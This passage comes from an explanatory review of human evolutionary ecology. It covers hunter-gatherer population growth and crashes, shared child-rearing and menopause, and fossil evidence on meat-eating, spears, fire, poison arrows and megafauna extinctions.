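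Recent foragers may be a poor guide to the past. The Hadza benefited when colonial authorities pacified neighbouring herders who had been invading their land, and outside contact has often reduced warfare. But ancient foragers may have been better off in other ways. Measles and cholera need large populations to keep spreading, so they probably affected scattered bands less, and ancient foragers may have had good land that farmers now occupy.

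Gurven and Davison tested four ways of reducing population growth to zero. They first changed the average birth and death rates. The Hadza would need 4.2 births per woman instead of 6.2, or a life expectancy of 35 would have to fall to about 23, which is close to the lowest known for any hunter-gatherer group. Such changes are conceivable for the Hadza but not for every group. The Tsimane would need about two-thirds fewer births. Societies without contraception average about six births per woman, and only 7 of 75 in one sample had fewer than four.

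They then let birth and death rates vary at random from year to year, since bad years shrink a population more than good years grow it. For the Hadza, this required 35 times the variation seen between the human groups in the sample. When rates at different ages improved or worsened together, the required variation fell, but only to 13 times the observed amount.

The last test added catastrophes, such as famines, epidemics and wars. In the worst version, a catastrophe multiplied child deaths by five and adult deaths by 20 for a year. Such disasters would have had to strike the Hadza about every 13 years to cancel their growth. Living memory and written records, which go back about a century, show nothing of the kind.

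At its recorded birth and death rates, the average hunter-gatherer population would have to suffer the worst catastrophes every 21 years to offset its growth. If women had five births instead of about six and mortality was 20 per cent higher, one every 120 years would be enough. Gurven and Davison consider this combination the most realistic answer. In UC Santa Barbara's *The Population Paradox*, they describe the result as a saw-tooth pattern, in which long periods of growth end in sudden crashes. An anthropologist who visits at a random time will therefore usually find a growing population.

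With three things to adjust, though, some combination was likely to work. The exercise is good evidence against any single cause, but there is little direct evidence of how often prehistoric population crashes happened. Other researchers have assumed crashes in their models. *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul*, a simulation of how people spread through the ice-age landmass of Australia and New Guinea, gives each area a 14 per cent chance per generation of a catastrophe that kills about half the people there. The modellers chose those figures partly because long-term growth was known to be near zero, so the figures are not independent evidence of crashes.

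Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*, argue that much of the paradox comes from comparing two different measurements. Anthropologists count births and deaths over a few decades and usually find growth of 1 to 2 per cent. Archaeologists count radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more datable remains, and find growth of 0 to 0.31 per cent over centuries or millennia.

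Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested what radiocarbon dates can detect, using a simulated population of foragers that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years. They drew 5,000 dates from its history, added realistic dating errors and tried to reconstruct the population from the result. The reconstruction showed no booms or crashes, only a smooth curve with growth of about 0.1 per cent a year, which followed slow changes in how much food the environment could supply. Radiocarbon dates could therefore hide repeated doublings and collapses in a population.

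They also studied a real case, using tax records from the 1550s onward to follow Sámi communities in northern Norway and Finland. These people then lived by hunting and gathering and kept a few reindeer for transport and as decoys. In good periods their population grew by 1 to 3 per cent a year, centuries before modern medicine reached the region. It also crashed repeatedly. War between Russia and Sweden devastated the southern communities after 1577, and another collapse, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth and came with complaints of hunger and scarce game. The records cover only taxpayers, so some of the missing people may have moved away or become too poor to pay. Even so, the records are some of the best evidence that forager populations rise and fall like this.

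Foragers can grow in number quickly, but they cannot for long exceed what wild plants and animals provide, and their populations can crash. *Changes in limiting factors for forager population dynamics in Europe* likewise treats growth as the normal state of forager populations and examines what held it back. The speed of recovery matters most for human dominance. Epidemics after first contact killed an average of about 30 per cent of the people in affected Amazonian groups. A group growing at the Hadza rate would replace such a loss in about 26 years. The same growth rate would let a few migrants fill an empty valley within a few centuries, which is why Gurven and Davison call humans a colonising species.

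### A claimed bottleneck

Recovery would have mattered even more if human ancestors once came close to extinction. Geneticists can estimate the size of ancient breeding populations from the variation in living people's DNA. Kramer cites an estimate that numbers fell as low as 18,500 at some time in the last million years. In 2023 Hu and colleagues inferred that the ancestral population of living people shrank to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 900,000 years ago and stayed near that number for more than 100,000 years.

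Other geneticists have argued that this bottleneck is probably an artefact of the statistical method. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the growth rates found in life tables. Even very slow growth would have multiplied so small a population many times over, yet it would have had to go thousands of generations without either dying out or making a lasting recovery. But those ancestors were not *Homo sapiens* and may have bred more slowly, and some barrier could have confined them. The claim is too uncertain to support an explanation of human success.

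### How mothers shorten the interval

Nursing leaves a mother less energy for another pregnancy. Producing milk takes about 600 extra calories a day, according to Kramer in Sapiens. Human mothers nurse for two or three years, while other great apes nurse for four to six. A child weaned at that age still has milk teeth and little skill at finding food, so it cannot feed itself as a young chimpanzee does, and adults have to prepare its meals. Among the Pumé of Venezuela and the Efe of Central Africa, women spend about three hours a day cracking, pounding, grinding and cooking food to make it easier to chew and digest.

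Cerrito and colleagues estimate that without help, human mothers would give birth about eight years apart, because a child takes about that long to become able to feed itself. They note that birth rates are generally higher in mammals whose mothers get help feeding or carrying their young. Women in nearly all forager societies also nurse each other's babies, which great apes do not do.

In Xculoc, a Maya village of about 300 people in Mexico, Kramer saw women have more children after machines reduced the energy they spent on work. Until the 1970s, women there hauled water from a 50-metre well and ground maize by hand. Then the village got a petrol-driven water pump and two powered grinders, which saved a young woman about two and a half hours of work and 325 calories a day. Women began having children two years earlier, and those who started their families in the 1970s had eight to 12 children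 by 2003, significantly more than earlier generations.

A plausible mechanism is that heavy work suppresses the ovaries, as other studies have found. But the study covered one village with no comparison village, and other changes in the same years could have contributed. The Maya are also farmers, with a supply of maize that foragers lack. The case shows more convincingly that human fertility can rise substantially within a generation without any change in the people's biology.

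People other than the parents help raise children. Mothers in hunter-gatherer and farming societies provide only about half of the direct care an infant gets, and a Pumé infant has nine other carers on average. Kramer thinks researchers have paid too little attention to older children, who do most of the babysitting in many cultures. Children also help support the family. A Pumé boy who goes foraging brings home about 3,200 calories of fruit, and Hadza five-year-olds can supply half of their own food in some seasons. A 40-year-old Maya mother has an average of seven children at home, who together produce 60 per cent of what the family consumes.

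### Food, menopause and grandparents

Kraft and colleagues (2021) added up how much food adult hunter-gatherers produce. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* (Hagen, 2026) expresses their data on ten populations as multiples of one adult's daily needs, about 2,300 calories. Women produced between 0.4 and 1.6 times that amount and men between 1 and 2.4 times. Together, a woman and a man produced between 1.7 and 3.3 times one adult's needs, but they need 2 times that amount themselves. Even the most productive pair therefore has only enough left to feed 1.3 adults, which is little food for four growing children.

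Hagen used these figures to simulate a family's food budget from the mother's first birth at 20 until she would be 80. The simulated mother gave birth every three or four years and stopped at 30, 38, 50 or 60. Hagen varied how much the adults could produce, how quickly children learned to forage and how far success depended on strength or skill, which gave 7,776 combinations. Family members died at rates typical of hunter-gatherers.

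Nearly every family produced less food than it needed while the children were small. If births came three years apart and stopped when the mother was 38, about the usual age among hunter-gatherers, the average family began to produce a surplus when she was 45. Its shortfall over her adult life was no more than 40 calories a day. If births continued until she was 60, she would have had about ten children instead of six, too many for anyone to feed. The family would not have produced a surplus until she was 68, and its lifetime shortfall would have been about 500 calories a day.

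Children supplied about 60 per cent of their own needs on average, and without their work the simulated population ran short unless adults were extremely productive. Families also depended on one another. At the Hadza level of adult production, a family could get by without outside help in only 5 per cent of the combinations.

These results bear on why menopause evolved. Women commonly live for decades after their last birth, which is rare among mammals. According to the grandmother hypothesis, older women gained more descendants by feeding their grandchildren than by having more babies. In the rival "two-sex" hypothesis, grandfathers play an equal part, and among the Tsimane they provide more calories to grandchildren than grandmothers do. In a third account, menopause protected women from being left with infants after their husbands died. Hagen's simulation gives little support to the original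 form of this last account, because by the time the mother would have been 50, usually only one parent was still alive, and nearly half the time it was the father.

The simulation cannot separate the effects of grandmothers and grandfathers, because it tracks how much food people produce but not whom they give it to. It also assumes that births continue on schedule however hungry the family is. Real mothers have fewer babies when food is short, which would make a late menopause less disastrous. Cerrito and colleagues point out that chimpanzees lose their fertility at about the same age as women. Human ancestors may therefore have evolved longer lives rather than an earlier menopause, leaving them years to help after their childbearing ended.

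Kramer doubts that grandmothers can be the whole answer, because a Maya mother is 60 on average when her last child leaves home. This objection is strongest for women with very large families. The calculations support shared child-rearing in general more than they support the role of any particular helper. Two parents can rarely feed a human family alone, and the short birth interval depends on whoever has food to spare at the time.

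### Farming, industry and medicine

Wild food limits how many hunter-gatherers a region can support. Farming raised that limit, but populations still crashed. Historians have documented many famines and epidemics among farmers, and between 7,000 and 500 years ago the population grew by 0.07 per cent a year, a small fraction of what human fertility allows.

According to Sapiens, the population reached 1 billion just after 1800, 3 billion in 1960 and 6 billion in 1999. The doubling between 1960 and 1999 meant growth of about 1.8 per cent a year, only a little faster than the Hadza rate and less than half the Tsimane rate. In the industrial age, the species as a whole could for the first time keep up such growth for decades without exhausting its food or suffering a crash large enough to cancel the gain.

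It is unclear how much of the population growth under farming came from higher fertility and how much from better survival. Davison and Gurven compared five hunter-gatherer groups with five other societies, most of which farmed or herded. The other societies grew faster, mainly because people survived better at every age. But across all ten societies, those with higher fertility tended to grow faster, while life expectancy had no clear connection with growth. Five present-day societies are also weak evidence about the first farmers.

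The cause of population growth is clearer for the industrial age, when Kramer attributes most of it to better survival among infants and older people. In the Hadza data, if every girl lived through her childbearing years, R0 would rise from 1.49 to about 3, and growth from 1.4 to about 3.8 per cent a year, without any mother having more births. Longer life among people past childbearing also adds to the population, but only once, because it does not increase the number of births.

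Fertility has fallen in industrial countries as lifespans have risen, and the countries where people live longest tend to have the fewest births. When nearly every girl survives to have children, about 2.1 births per woman are enough to keep a population steady. Populations therefore grew fastest after death rates had fallen but before birth rates did.

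## Fossils and artefacts: weapons, fire and hunting

A population that can replace its losses still has to find food and protect its children from predators. Fossils and tools show roughly when hominins became better at both. The oldest of these finds come from upright apes that ate mostly plants, and some of the youngest come from hunters who poisoned their arrows. The table lists the main finds from oldest to youngest.

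| Approximate age | Place | Find |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 million years | Dikika, Ethiopia | Two animal bones with disputed cut marks |
| 2.6 to 2.2 million years | Gona and Bouri, Ethiopia; Lokalalei, Kenya | Early traces of butchery with stone tools |
| 1.84 million years | Olduvai Gorge, Tanzania | Bones from carcasses that hominins apparently reached first |
| 780,000 years | Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, Israel | Signs of fire use |
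| 400,000 years | Clacton-on-Sea, England | Fragment of a yew spear |
| 400,000 years | Barnham, England | Hearths, with mineral fragments for striking sparks |
| 200,000 years (earlier estimates: 300,000 to 400,000) | Schöningen, Germany | Complete wooden spears among butchered horses |
| 60,000 years | Umhlatuzana, South Africa | Stone arrow tips with traces of plant poison |
| 31,000 years | Maisières-Canal, Belgium | Stone points launched with a spearthrower |

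### Hominins as prey

Large carnivores lived alongside hominins at almost every archaeological site from the Pliocene and Pleistocene (about 5.3 million to 12,000 years ago), and sometimes ate the hominins. *Pleistocene Hominins as a Resource for Carnivores* describes a thigh bone with carnivore tooth marks from Thomas Quarry I in Morocco, about 500,000 years old. The animal that chewed the bone may have found the person already dead.

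The bone is about 1.3 million years younger than CARTA's date for the start of human dominance. It shows that other animals still ate hominins long after hominins had stone tools and larger brains. But one chewed bone does not refute CARTA's date, since lions and crocodiles still kill people today.

### Stone tools before large brains

A sharp stone flake can cut hide that human teeth cannot pierce, and a heavy stone can break open a bone for its marrow. The earliest possible traces of butchery are on two animal bones from Dikika. According to *Human Digestive Physiology and Evolutionary Diet*, the bones have V-shaped cuts and signs of pounding that trampling by animals does not explain. If the marks are from butchery, the butcher was *Australopithecus afarensis*, a hominin that walked upright and had a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's.

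Other researchers dispute the Dikika marks. In *No sustained increase in zooarchaeological evidence for carnivory*, Barr, Pobiner and colleagues (2022) date the earliest butchery with Oldowan tools (simple flakes and the stones they came from) to between 2.6 and 2.2 million years ago. They point out that palaeontologists have thoroughly searched East African deposits from 3.4 to 2.6 million years ago and found no other cut-marked bones. Regular butchery therefore probably began around 2.6 million years ago, or was at least very rare before then.

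That is still about 700,000 years before *Homo erectus* appeared in East Africa. Its brain averaged about 900 cubic centimetres, roughly two-thirds the size of a modern human's, and the earlier toolmakers had even smaller brains. Hominins therefore did not need a large brain to cut up a carcass, though a large brain may have helped them get carcasses more often.

A cut mark is evidence of a single meal, while teeth better show what an individual usually ate, because enamel preserves nitrogen for millions of years. Nitrogen comes in a light and a heavy form, and the share of the heavy form rises at each step up the food chain. In modern African mammals, the gap between plant-eaters and carnivores is 3.7 parts per thousand, according to *Tooth enamel nitrogen isotope composition records trophic position*.

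*Australopithecus at Sterkfontein did not consume substantial mammalian meat* (2025) applies this method to seven *Australopithecus* teeth from the Sterkfontein caves in South Africa and to teeth from other mammals found there. The seven individuals had varied diets based on plants. Lüdecke, the study's first author, told Science News that they could still have eaten meat occasionally, or eaten a lot of termites (*Early human ancestors didn't regularly eat meat*).

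Thackeray (2025), in *Australopithecus at Sterkfontein, South Africa*, objects that the seven teeth may not represent the whole population. Trees and shrubs leave a different carbon signature from tropical grasses in the teeth of animals that eat them, and meat-eaters' teeth carry the signature of what their prey ate. All seven teeth had signatures towards the tree-and-shrub end of the range, but an earlier study of 13 other Sterkfontein teeth included several with a strong grass signature. Thackeray suggests that those individuals ate grazing animals such as wildebeest.

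They could also have eaten grasses or sedges themselves. Measuring nitrogen in the same teeth would test Thackeray's idea, but the result might not be clear, because the nitrogen values of the seven teeth already differ by 6.7 parts per thousand, far more than the usual gap between plant-eaters and carnivores. Thackeray also notes that some plant-eaters have high values, which he links partly to shortage of water.

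*Possible Brucellosis in an Early Hominin Skeleton from Sterkfontein, South Africa* (D'Anastasio, Zipfel and colleagues, 2009) describes spinal damage in a skeleton from the same caves. The damage looked like brucellosis, an infection people usually catch from animal foods, though an earlier study had attributed it to an injury. The diagnosis is doubtful, and a single meal could cause the infection, so this finding does not outweigh the chemical evidence. The best interpretation for now is that these hominins ate mostly plants and occasionally some meat.

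### Meat and *Homo erectus*

Many anthropologists think that eating meat made the evolution of *Homo erectus* possible. The species had a larger brain and body than earlier hominins, and apparently a smaller gut. A richer diet would explain how the smaller gut could support the larger brain and body. Archaeologists have also found many more cut-marked bones from after the species appeared, 1.9 million years ago, than from before.

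Barr and colleagues suspected that this increase came from more digging. They gathered records of cut or broken bones from 59 layers at sites in nine parts of East Africa, dated between 2.6 and 1.2 million years ago. They divided this time into 100,000-year periods and counted the known fossil species from each. A high count usually means that many fossils survive from a period and that people have searched hard for them. The team then calculated how much evidence of butchery each period should have yielded, given how heavily it had been sampled, and compared this with what archaeologists had found.

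Sampling alone accounted for 36 to 44 per cent of the variation between periods. Once the team corrected for it, the evidence of meat eating showed no lasting rise after *Homo erectus* appeared. Two periods, around 1.85 and 1.35 million years ago, still had far more evidence than expected, which the team attributes to decades of intensive work at Olduvai Gorge. In George Washington University's *New Study Calls Into Question the Importance of Meat Eating*, Briana Pobiner, who had studied cut-marked fossils for more than 20 years, said the result was a big surprise to her.

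Correcting for fossil sampling may also remove a real change in behaviour, because sampling improves at 1.9 million years ago, just when *Homo erectus* appears. With only 14 periods to compare, a moderate rise would be easy to miss. The number of cut-marked bones is also a poor guide to how much of the diet was meat. Barr and colleagues have removed a main reason for thinking that *Homo erectus* ate much more meat than earlier hominins did, but they have not shown that it ate the same amount. The rival explanations for its body, cooking and food provided by grandmothers, have no better support. Barr and colleagues call the direct archaeological evidence for all of them tenuous.

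There is clearer evidence that some hominins of this age got to carcasses early. *Computer vision supports primary access to meat by early Homo* and *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* both examine bones from Olduvai Gorge to test whether hominins lived off the leftovers of big cats. If cats had eaten first, they should have left tooth marks on the bones and little flesh for hominins to cut. The cut marks instead match the butchery of whole carcasses. Image-recognition software identified all but one of the tooth marks as those of hyenas, which could have come for the scraps after the hominins had finished.

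A whole carcass does not prove that hominins hunted the animal, because they might have found it dead or driven a big cat off a fresh kill. But a group that regularly got whole carcasses must have either killed animals or driven off the predators that did, and either is remarkable for apes with small teeth and no claws.

The strongest claim about meat is that hominins became top carnivores. *Reverse-engineering the Venus figurines* summarises the case that they moved from low to high in the food chain during the Pleistocene. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* (2025) argues that hunting returned much more energy than gathering, especially when large prey was more common than it is now, and treats *Homo erectus* as a habitual hunter of large animals. *Man the Fat Hunter* (2011) points out that elephant remains are common at sites with *Homo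 erectus* handaxes.

Elephant bones can make meat seem a larger part of the diet than it was, because they last far longer than fruit or roots. Diets also varied too much for a single label. Recent hunter-gatherers have obtained from 5 to 90 per cent of their energy from meat. *Ecology of a widespread large omnivore, Homo sapiens* says that Neanderthals got most of their protein from large plant-eaters, while *Homo sapiens* in Europe ate a wider range of smaller animals and fish. *Isotopic evidence of high reliance on plant food* finds that Later Stone Age hunter-gatherers at Taforalt in Morocco depended heavily on plants.

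The top-carnivore claim and the result from Barr and colleagues can both be partly right, because meat-eating could have increased after 1.2 million years ago, where their data end. For human dominance, it may matter more that hominins, unlike lions, could live mostly on plants where game was scarce and as hunters elsewhere.

### The decline of Africa's large carnivores

If hominins were taking carcasses from 1.8 million years ago or earlier, other meat-eaters may have suffered. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) compared carnivore extinction rates in the fossil record of the last four million years with changes in vegetation, climate and hominin brain size. Brain size served as a measure of how capable hominins had become. Large carnivores died out faster as hominin brains grew, and their extinction rate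 also tracked changes in vegetation.

A correlation between brain size and extinctions is weak evidence that hominins caused them, because brain size rose over most of the period and would correlate with almost anything else that rose. The timing also fits only partly. According to *Temporal Change in Functional Richness and Evenness*, the number of East African carnivore species peaked between 3.6 and 3.0 million years ago and then gradually fell. Hominins of that time had small brains and left almost no trace of meat-eating.

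But the decline in carnivore species had two causes, at different times. From the later Pliocene, few new species evolved to replace the ones that died out, and hominins probably had little to do with that. Extinction rates rose slightly at first and then greatly in the Pleistocene, when hominins were butchering animals, so hominins could have caused the later losses.

Hominins could plausibly have contributed to the extinction of large carnivores in East Africa by taking their prey, even without killing the carnivores themselves, but the evidence for this is weak. Big cats breed slowly, so a small but steady loss of prey could have kept their births below their deaths for thousands of years. However, hominins were few and scattered, and nobody has shown that they took enough prey to have this effect. The later disappearance of megafauna (animals above about 45 kg) outside Africa is easier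 to study because people arrived there at a particular time. In East Africa, hominins and carnivores evolved side by side, so there is no date of arrival to compare with the extinctions.

### Throwing instead of biting

A lion has to touch its prey to kill it, which brings it within reach of hooves and horns. Humans with spears can strike from several metres away, so they only have to get close enough to throw and don't have to match an impala's acceleration the way a cheetah must.

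Other great apes throw, but usually underarm, over short distances and with poor aim, according to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*. A human thrower twists the trunk, and the shoulder takes up the energy and sends it down the arm, so the object moves fastest as it leaves the hand. *Homo erectus* was the first hominin with a shoulder close to the modern shape. Its ancestors may already have thrown sticks and stones to keep scavengers off a carcass.

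Some researchers have argued from arm bones that only *Homo sapiens* was a regular thrower, and that earlier spears were for stabbing. Others thought a heavy wooden spear was accurate only to 5 or 10 metres. In *External ballistics of Pleistocene hand-thrown spears*, Milks, Parker and Pope (2019) tested this range limit with copies of a spear from Schöningen. Earlier experiments had often used unskilled throwers, so they recruited six men trained in the javelin. Each man threw 20 times, mostly at hay bales 5 to 25 metres away.

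| Distance to target | Throws that hit |
|---|---|
| 5 metres | 58% |
| 10 metres | 25% |
| 15 metres | 25% |
| 20 metres | 17% |
| 25 metres | 0% |

Standing the bale upright raised the hit rate at 10 metres from 17 to 33 per cent, so a standing horse might have been easier to hit than these figures suggest. When thrown for distance, the spears travelled 19 to 31 metres but rarely landed point first.

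The spears hit at an average of 16.6 metres per second, faster than any person can run. The energy of a moving object is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so a heavy spear can do a lot of damage without moving very fast. The spears' energy averaged 108 joules, more than the highest value Milks and colleagues had found for arrows or spearthrower darts. A 30-gram arrow would have to travel at about 85 metres per second to match it. The spears also lost almost no speed in flight, contrary to what critics of hand-thrown spears had assumed.

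The trial used a stationary hay bale as the target and did not test how deeply a spear would go into an animal. On the other hand, the athletes had not grown up hunting with wooden spears. According to one source, the Tiwi of northern Australia were accurate at up to 50 metres, although they preferred to get closer. The least experienced athlete in the trial threw with the least force and hit the target least often. A spear makes up for a weak body only after years of practice, and children in a hunting group would have had time to practise during their long dependence on adults.

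The Schöningen spears come from an opencast mine in northern Germany. *The wooden artifacts from Schöningen’s Spear Horizon* (Leder, Lehmann and colleagues, 2024) lists 187 wooden objects from the site, including at least ten spears and seven throwing sticks. Around them lay the butchered remains of more than 50 horses. Hunters had apparently ambushed the animals repeatedly at the edge of a lake. *A double-pointed wooden throwing stick from Schöningen, Germany* cites similar throwing sticks from Tasmania that flew 37 metres.

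Archaeologists first estimated that the Schöningen spears were about 400,000 years old, and later 300,000, but without dating the spear layer itself. *Revised age for Schöningen hunting spears indicates intensification of Neanderthal cooperative behavior* (Hutson, Bittmann and colleagues, 2025) puts them at about 200,000. The team measured amino acids, the building blocks of protein, in fossils from the layer. Living things make proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. After death, these slowly turn into their right-handed mirror images, so the more right-handed ones a fossil contains, the older it is.

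The new date depends mainly on four opercula, the hard lids with which water snails close their shells. Heat speeds up the chemical change, so Hutson and colleagues compared the lids with others from sites of known age and similar climate. Tests on horse teeth and tiny crustaceans gave similar ages, but the team calls those methods experimental. Burnt flint from an older layer in the mine had already been dated to about 321,000 years ago, so the spears must be younger. The old date of 400,000 years ago looks wrong, but the new one could change as researchers test more samples.

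Hutson and colleagues conclude that Neanderthals made the spears. Evidence from several sites shows that people hunted in groups at that time. Hunting with spears is still an old invention despite the correction, because the Clacton fragment is about 400,000 years old. Wood almost always rots, so the first spears were probably older than any that archaeologists will find. The shoulder of *Homo erectus* would have allowed it to throw sharpened sticks a million years earlier, but nobody can tell from the surviving record whether it did.

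People also continued to use thrusting spears. *First direct evidence of lion hunting* describes a 48,000-year-old cave lion from Siegsdorf in Germany with a wound in one rib, probably from a Neanderthal's wooden spear. This is the earliest direct evidence of people killing a large predator, although Neanderthals had skinned a lion at least 190,000 years ago. Longer-range weapons came later, or at least the evidence for them is later. Coppe, Taipale and Rots (2023), in *Terminal ballistic analysis of impact fractures reveals the use of spearthrower*, compared the breaks in stone points with the stresses of different weapons. They concluded that hunters in Belgium were using spearthrowers 31,000 years ago. A spearthrower is a stick that holds the end of a dart and extends the thrower's arm.

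### Running down prey

People without good weapons may have hunted large animals by chasing them until they collapsed. In this method, called persistence hunting, the hunter tracks an antelope through the heat of the day and keeps it moving. A running antelope cools itself mainly by panting and eventually overheats, while a person can sweat and keep going. The method relies on endurance, and humans have more of it than other primates.

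The human body looks suited to persistence hunting. *Cultural variation in running techniques among non-industrial societies* lists features of the muscles, skeleton, heart, lungs, cooling system and nerves that help people run long distances. Many of these features probably go back to early *Homo*. *Variation in Foot Strike Patterns during Running among Habitually Barefoot Populations* notes that hunters in the Kalahari have completed such hunts in recent times, over 25 to 35 kilometres. They averaged only 1.7 to 2.8 metres per second because they mixed running with walking. An ordinary healthy adult can reach that speed, so the hunt requires stamina and good tracking more than exceptional athletic ability.

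It is unclear how often anyone practised persistence hunting. The Hadza do not do it, and nobody knows how common it was even in the Kalahari. But modern foragers have bows and other weapons that early *Homo* lacked, so their habits are a poor guide to how early *Homo* hunted. Another objection is that persistence hunting takes a lot of energy. *The fitness costs and benefits of hunter-gatherer locomotor engagement* estimates that an average hunt lasts about two days and that each hunter uses 25.5 megajoules a day, while Hadza men normally use 8 to 14.

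That is exhausting but could still be worthwhile. The full 51 megajoules is about as much energy as 10 kilograms of lean meat contains, so a large antelope would give one runner several times the energy used in the hunt. Failed hunts, injuries and days of recovery would reduce that gain and limit how often a person could try. Early *Homo* could probably have hunted this way, at least in hot, open country. We cannot tell from fossils whether it did, because legs suited to long distances would have been just as useful for walking between scattered patches of food or reaching a dead animal before hyenas did.

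### Fire

People are easy prey when asleep, and even when awake they are slow and see badly in the dark. Fire keeps many predators away without a fight, and cooking makes food easier to chew and digest.

Burnt remains alone do not prove that people made a fire, since lightning could have started it or people could have taken burning wood from a wildfire and kept it alight. Barnham, an old clay pit in Suffolk, drew wide attention in December 2025 because it held evidence of fire-making. Davis's *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England* describes patches of reddened, cracked flint where people had sat making tools around campfires. It also describes two fragments of pyrite found with the flint, each about two centimetres long. Pyrite produces sparks when struck with flint, and it does not occur naturally in that area.

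Before the Barnham find, the oldest confirmed fire-making was about 50,000 years old and came from Neanderthal sites in northern France, according to PBS's *Humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than previously thought, study finds* (2025). Barnham has no human fossils, but early Neanderthals probably made the fires there too. Chris Stringer, an expert on human evolution whom Davis quotes, infers this from a skull of about the same age found at Swanscombe, also in England.

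Archaeologists who had not worked on the excavation found the case convincing. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Evidence found that humans made fire 400,000 years ago* (2025), Juan Manuel Jiménez Arenas cited chemical analyses that showed repeated burning above 700 °C. Andreu Ollé, who has published with one of the excavators, also thought the evidence solid, though he has found it easier to light a fire by rubbing pieces of wood together. Wooden fire-drills would rot, so people may have made fire long before anyone carried pyrite to Barnham. Ollé also noted that well-studied sites of similar age, such as Atapuerca in Spain, have no sign of fire, so some groups apparently lived without it.

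Early humans used fire before they could make it. *Man the Fat Hunter* accepts the evidence of fire use at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov about 780,000 years ago, but says that habitual use became widespread only after 400,000 years ago. A cave in south-eastern Spain has burnt remains from nearly 900,000 years ago, though natural fires may have burnt them. Fire taken from a natural blaze deters a lion as well as any other fire, but only until it goes out. People who could light their own fires could sleep safely wherever they went, including in new and colder regions.

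These dates are a problem for Richard Wrangham's proposal that cooking shaped the human body, if he means the change that produced *Homo erectus*. The species appeared more than a million years before the fires at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov. Older hearths could have vanished, but missing hearths are not evidence for his proposal. *A bioenergetic approach* suggests that the first fire users wanted to preserve meat and protect it from other animals, and that cooking was an extra benefit. That would make sense for people who had killed an elephant and could not eat it all in a day. This idea is hard to test because a fire for drying meat and a fire for roasting it may leave the same ash.

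### Traps and poison

Hares and birds are too quick to chase and too small to be worth a long hunt. A snare or net catches them with little strength or speed, even while the hunter is elsewhere. *Ecology of a widespread large omnivore, Homo sapiens* says that people were hunting and trapping fast small game by the end of the Pleistocene, about 12,000 years ago. These animals breed quickly, so people could keep catching them where slow breeders such as tortoises had become scarce. Cord and thin wood rarely survive, so archaeologists often have to infer traps from the bones of animals that would have been hard to catch any other way.

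Poison lets a weak weapon kill a large animal. The San of southern Africa hunted with arrows so light that they would probably have been useless against big game without poison, according to *Potential biomarkers for southern African hunter-gatherer arrow poisons*. A hunter only had to break the animal's skin and then track it, sometimes for days, until the poison took effect.

Hunters were poisoning arrows at least 60,000 years ago. *Direct evidence for poison use on microlithic arrowheads in Southern Africa* (Isaksson, Högberg and Lombard, 2026) reports two toxic compounds, buphandrine and epibuphanisine, in residues on small stone tips from Umhlatuzana Rock Shelter in KwaZulu-Natal. These compounds come only from plants of the amaryllis family native to the region. The most likely source is the bulb of *Boophone disticha*, which hunters also used for arrow poison in historical times.

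Earlier evidence of poison was less certain. A bone point of about the same age from Klasies River, also in South Africa, has a black coating where poison would go, but nobody has identified what it contains. A 24,000-year-old stick from Border Cave has traces that could come from ricin, the poison in castor beans, or from a harmless plant. The Umhlatuzana compounds are much more specific, so Isaksson and colleagues can call them the first direct evidence of this plant poison on Pleistocene weapons.

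Hunting with poisoned arrows takes a lot of knowledge. Someone has to find the right bulb, extract the juice, keep it off their skin, fix it to the tip, and trust that an animal running away with a scratch will die. One observant hunter might have worked this out after seeing an animal sicken from eating the plant, or the method could be a product of cumulative culture. The residue is compatible with either explanation. Archaeologists can date a tool and often show what people used it for, but they can rarely tell from the object whether its maker understood why it worked or had copied an older hunter.

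## Extinctions that followed human expansion

Over roughly the last 60,000 years, *Homo sapiens* spread from Africa through Eurasia, Australia, the Americas and eventually the remotest islands. Most of the world's largest land animals died out in the same period, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and a marsupial as heavy as a rhinoceros. Weapons and butchered bones show only that people could kill large animals. The overlap in timing is better evidence that they killed enough to wipe out species.

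*The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more. Only 11 survived to the year 1000. Very few mammals under 10 kilograms died out on the continents.

Scientists have argued about the cause of these extinctions for more than 200 years, and the main explanations they now consider are climate change and people. Svenning and colleagues think a good explanation has to account for why the losses were worldwide, fell mainly on large animals, affected every climate zone and came at very different times in different places. The woolly mammoth might have died out because the cold northern grasslands shrank, but most of the extinct species lived in temperate or tropical climates.

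### Matching arrivals with extinctions

If people caused the extinctions, large animals should have disappeared around or after the time people arrived, regardless of the climate. The table gives dates from the review by Svenning and colleagues.

| Place | When large animals died out |
|---|---|
| Australia and New Guinea | mostly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago |
| Japan | 25,000 to 16,000 years ago |
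| North and South America | from 20,000–15,000 to 7,000–5,000 years ago |
| California Channel Islands | about 13,000 years ago |
| Sardinia | about 7,500 years ago |
| Antilles | about 4,000 years ago |
| New Caledonia | about 3,000 years ago |
| Madagascar | about 1,000 years ago |
| New Zealand | about 600 years ago |

Islands provide the most persuasive evidence that humans caused these extinctions. New Zealand's moas, giant flightless birds, survived the end of the last ice age and another 11,000 years of fairly stable climate. They vanished about a century after the first people settled there, so it is very hard to blame the climate for their extinction.

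Hunting did not necessarily cause every island extinction, however. *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* (Godfrey, Klukkert and colleagues, 2025) concludes that drought started the decline of large native animals in the driest part of the island, while the arrival of farmers and herders started it in wetter parts. The spread of farming and herding then wiped out these animals across the island. Farmers and herders cleared land and brought livestock, so they could destroy a species without hunting it much.

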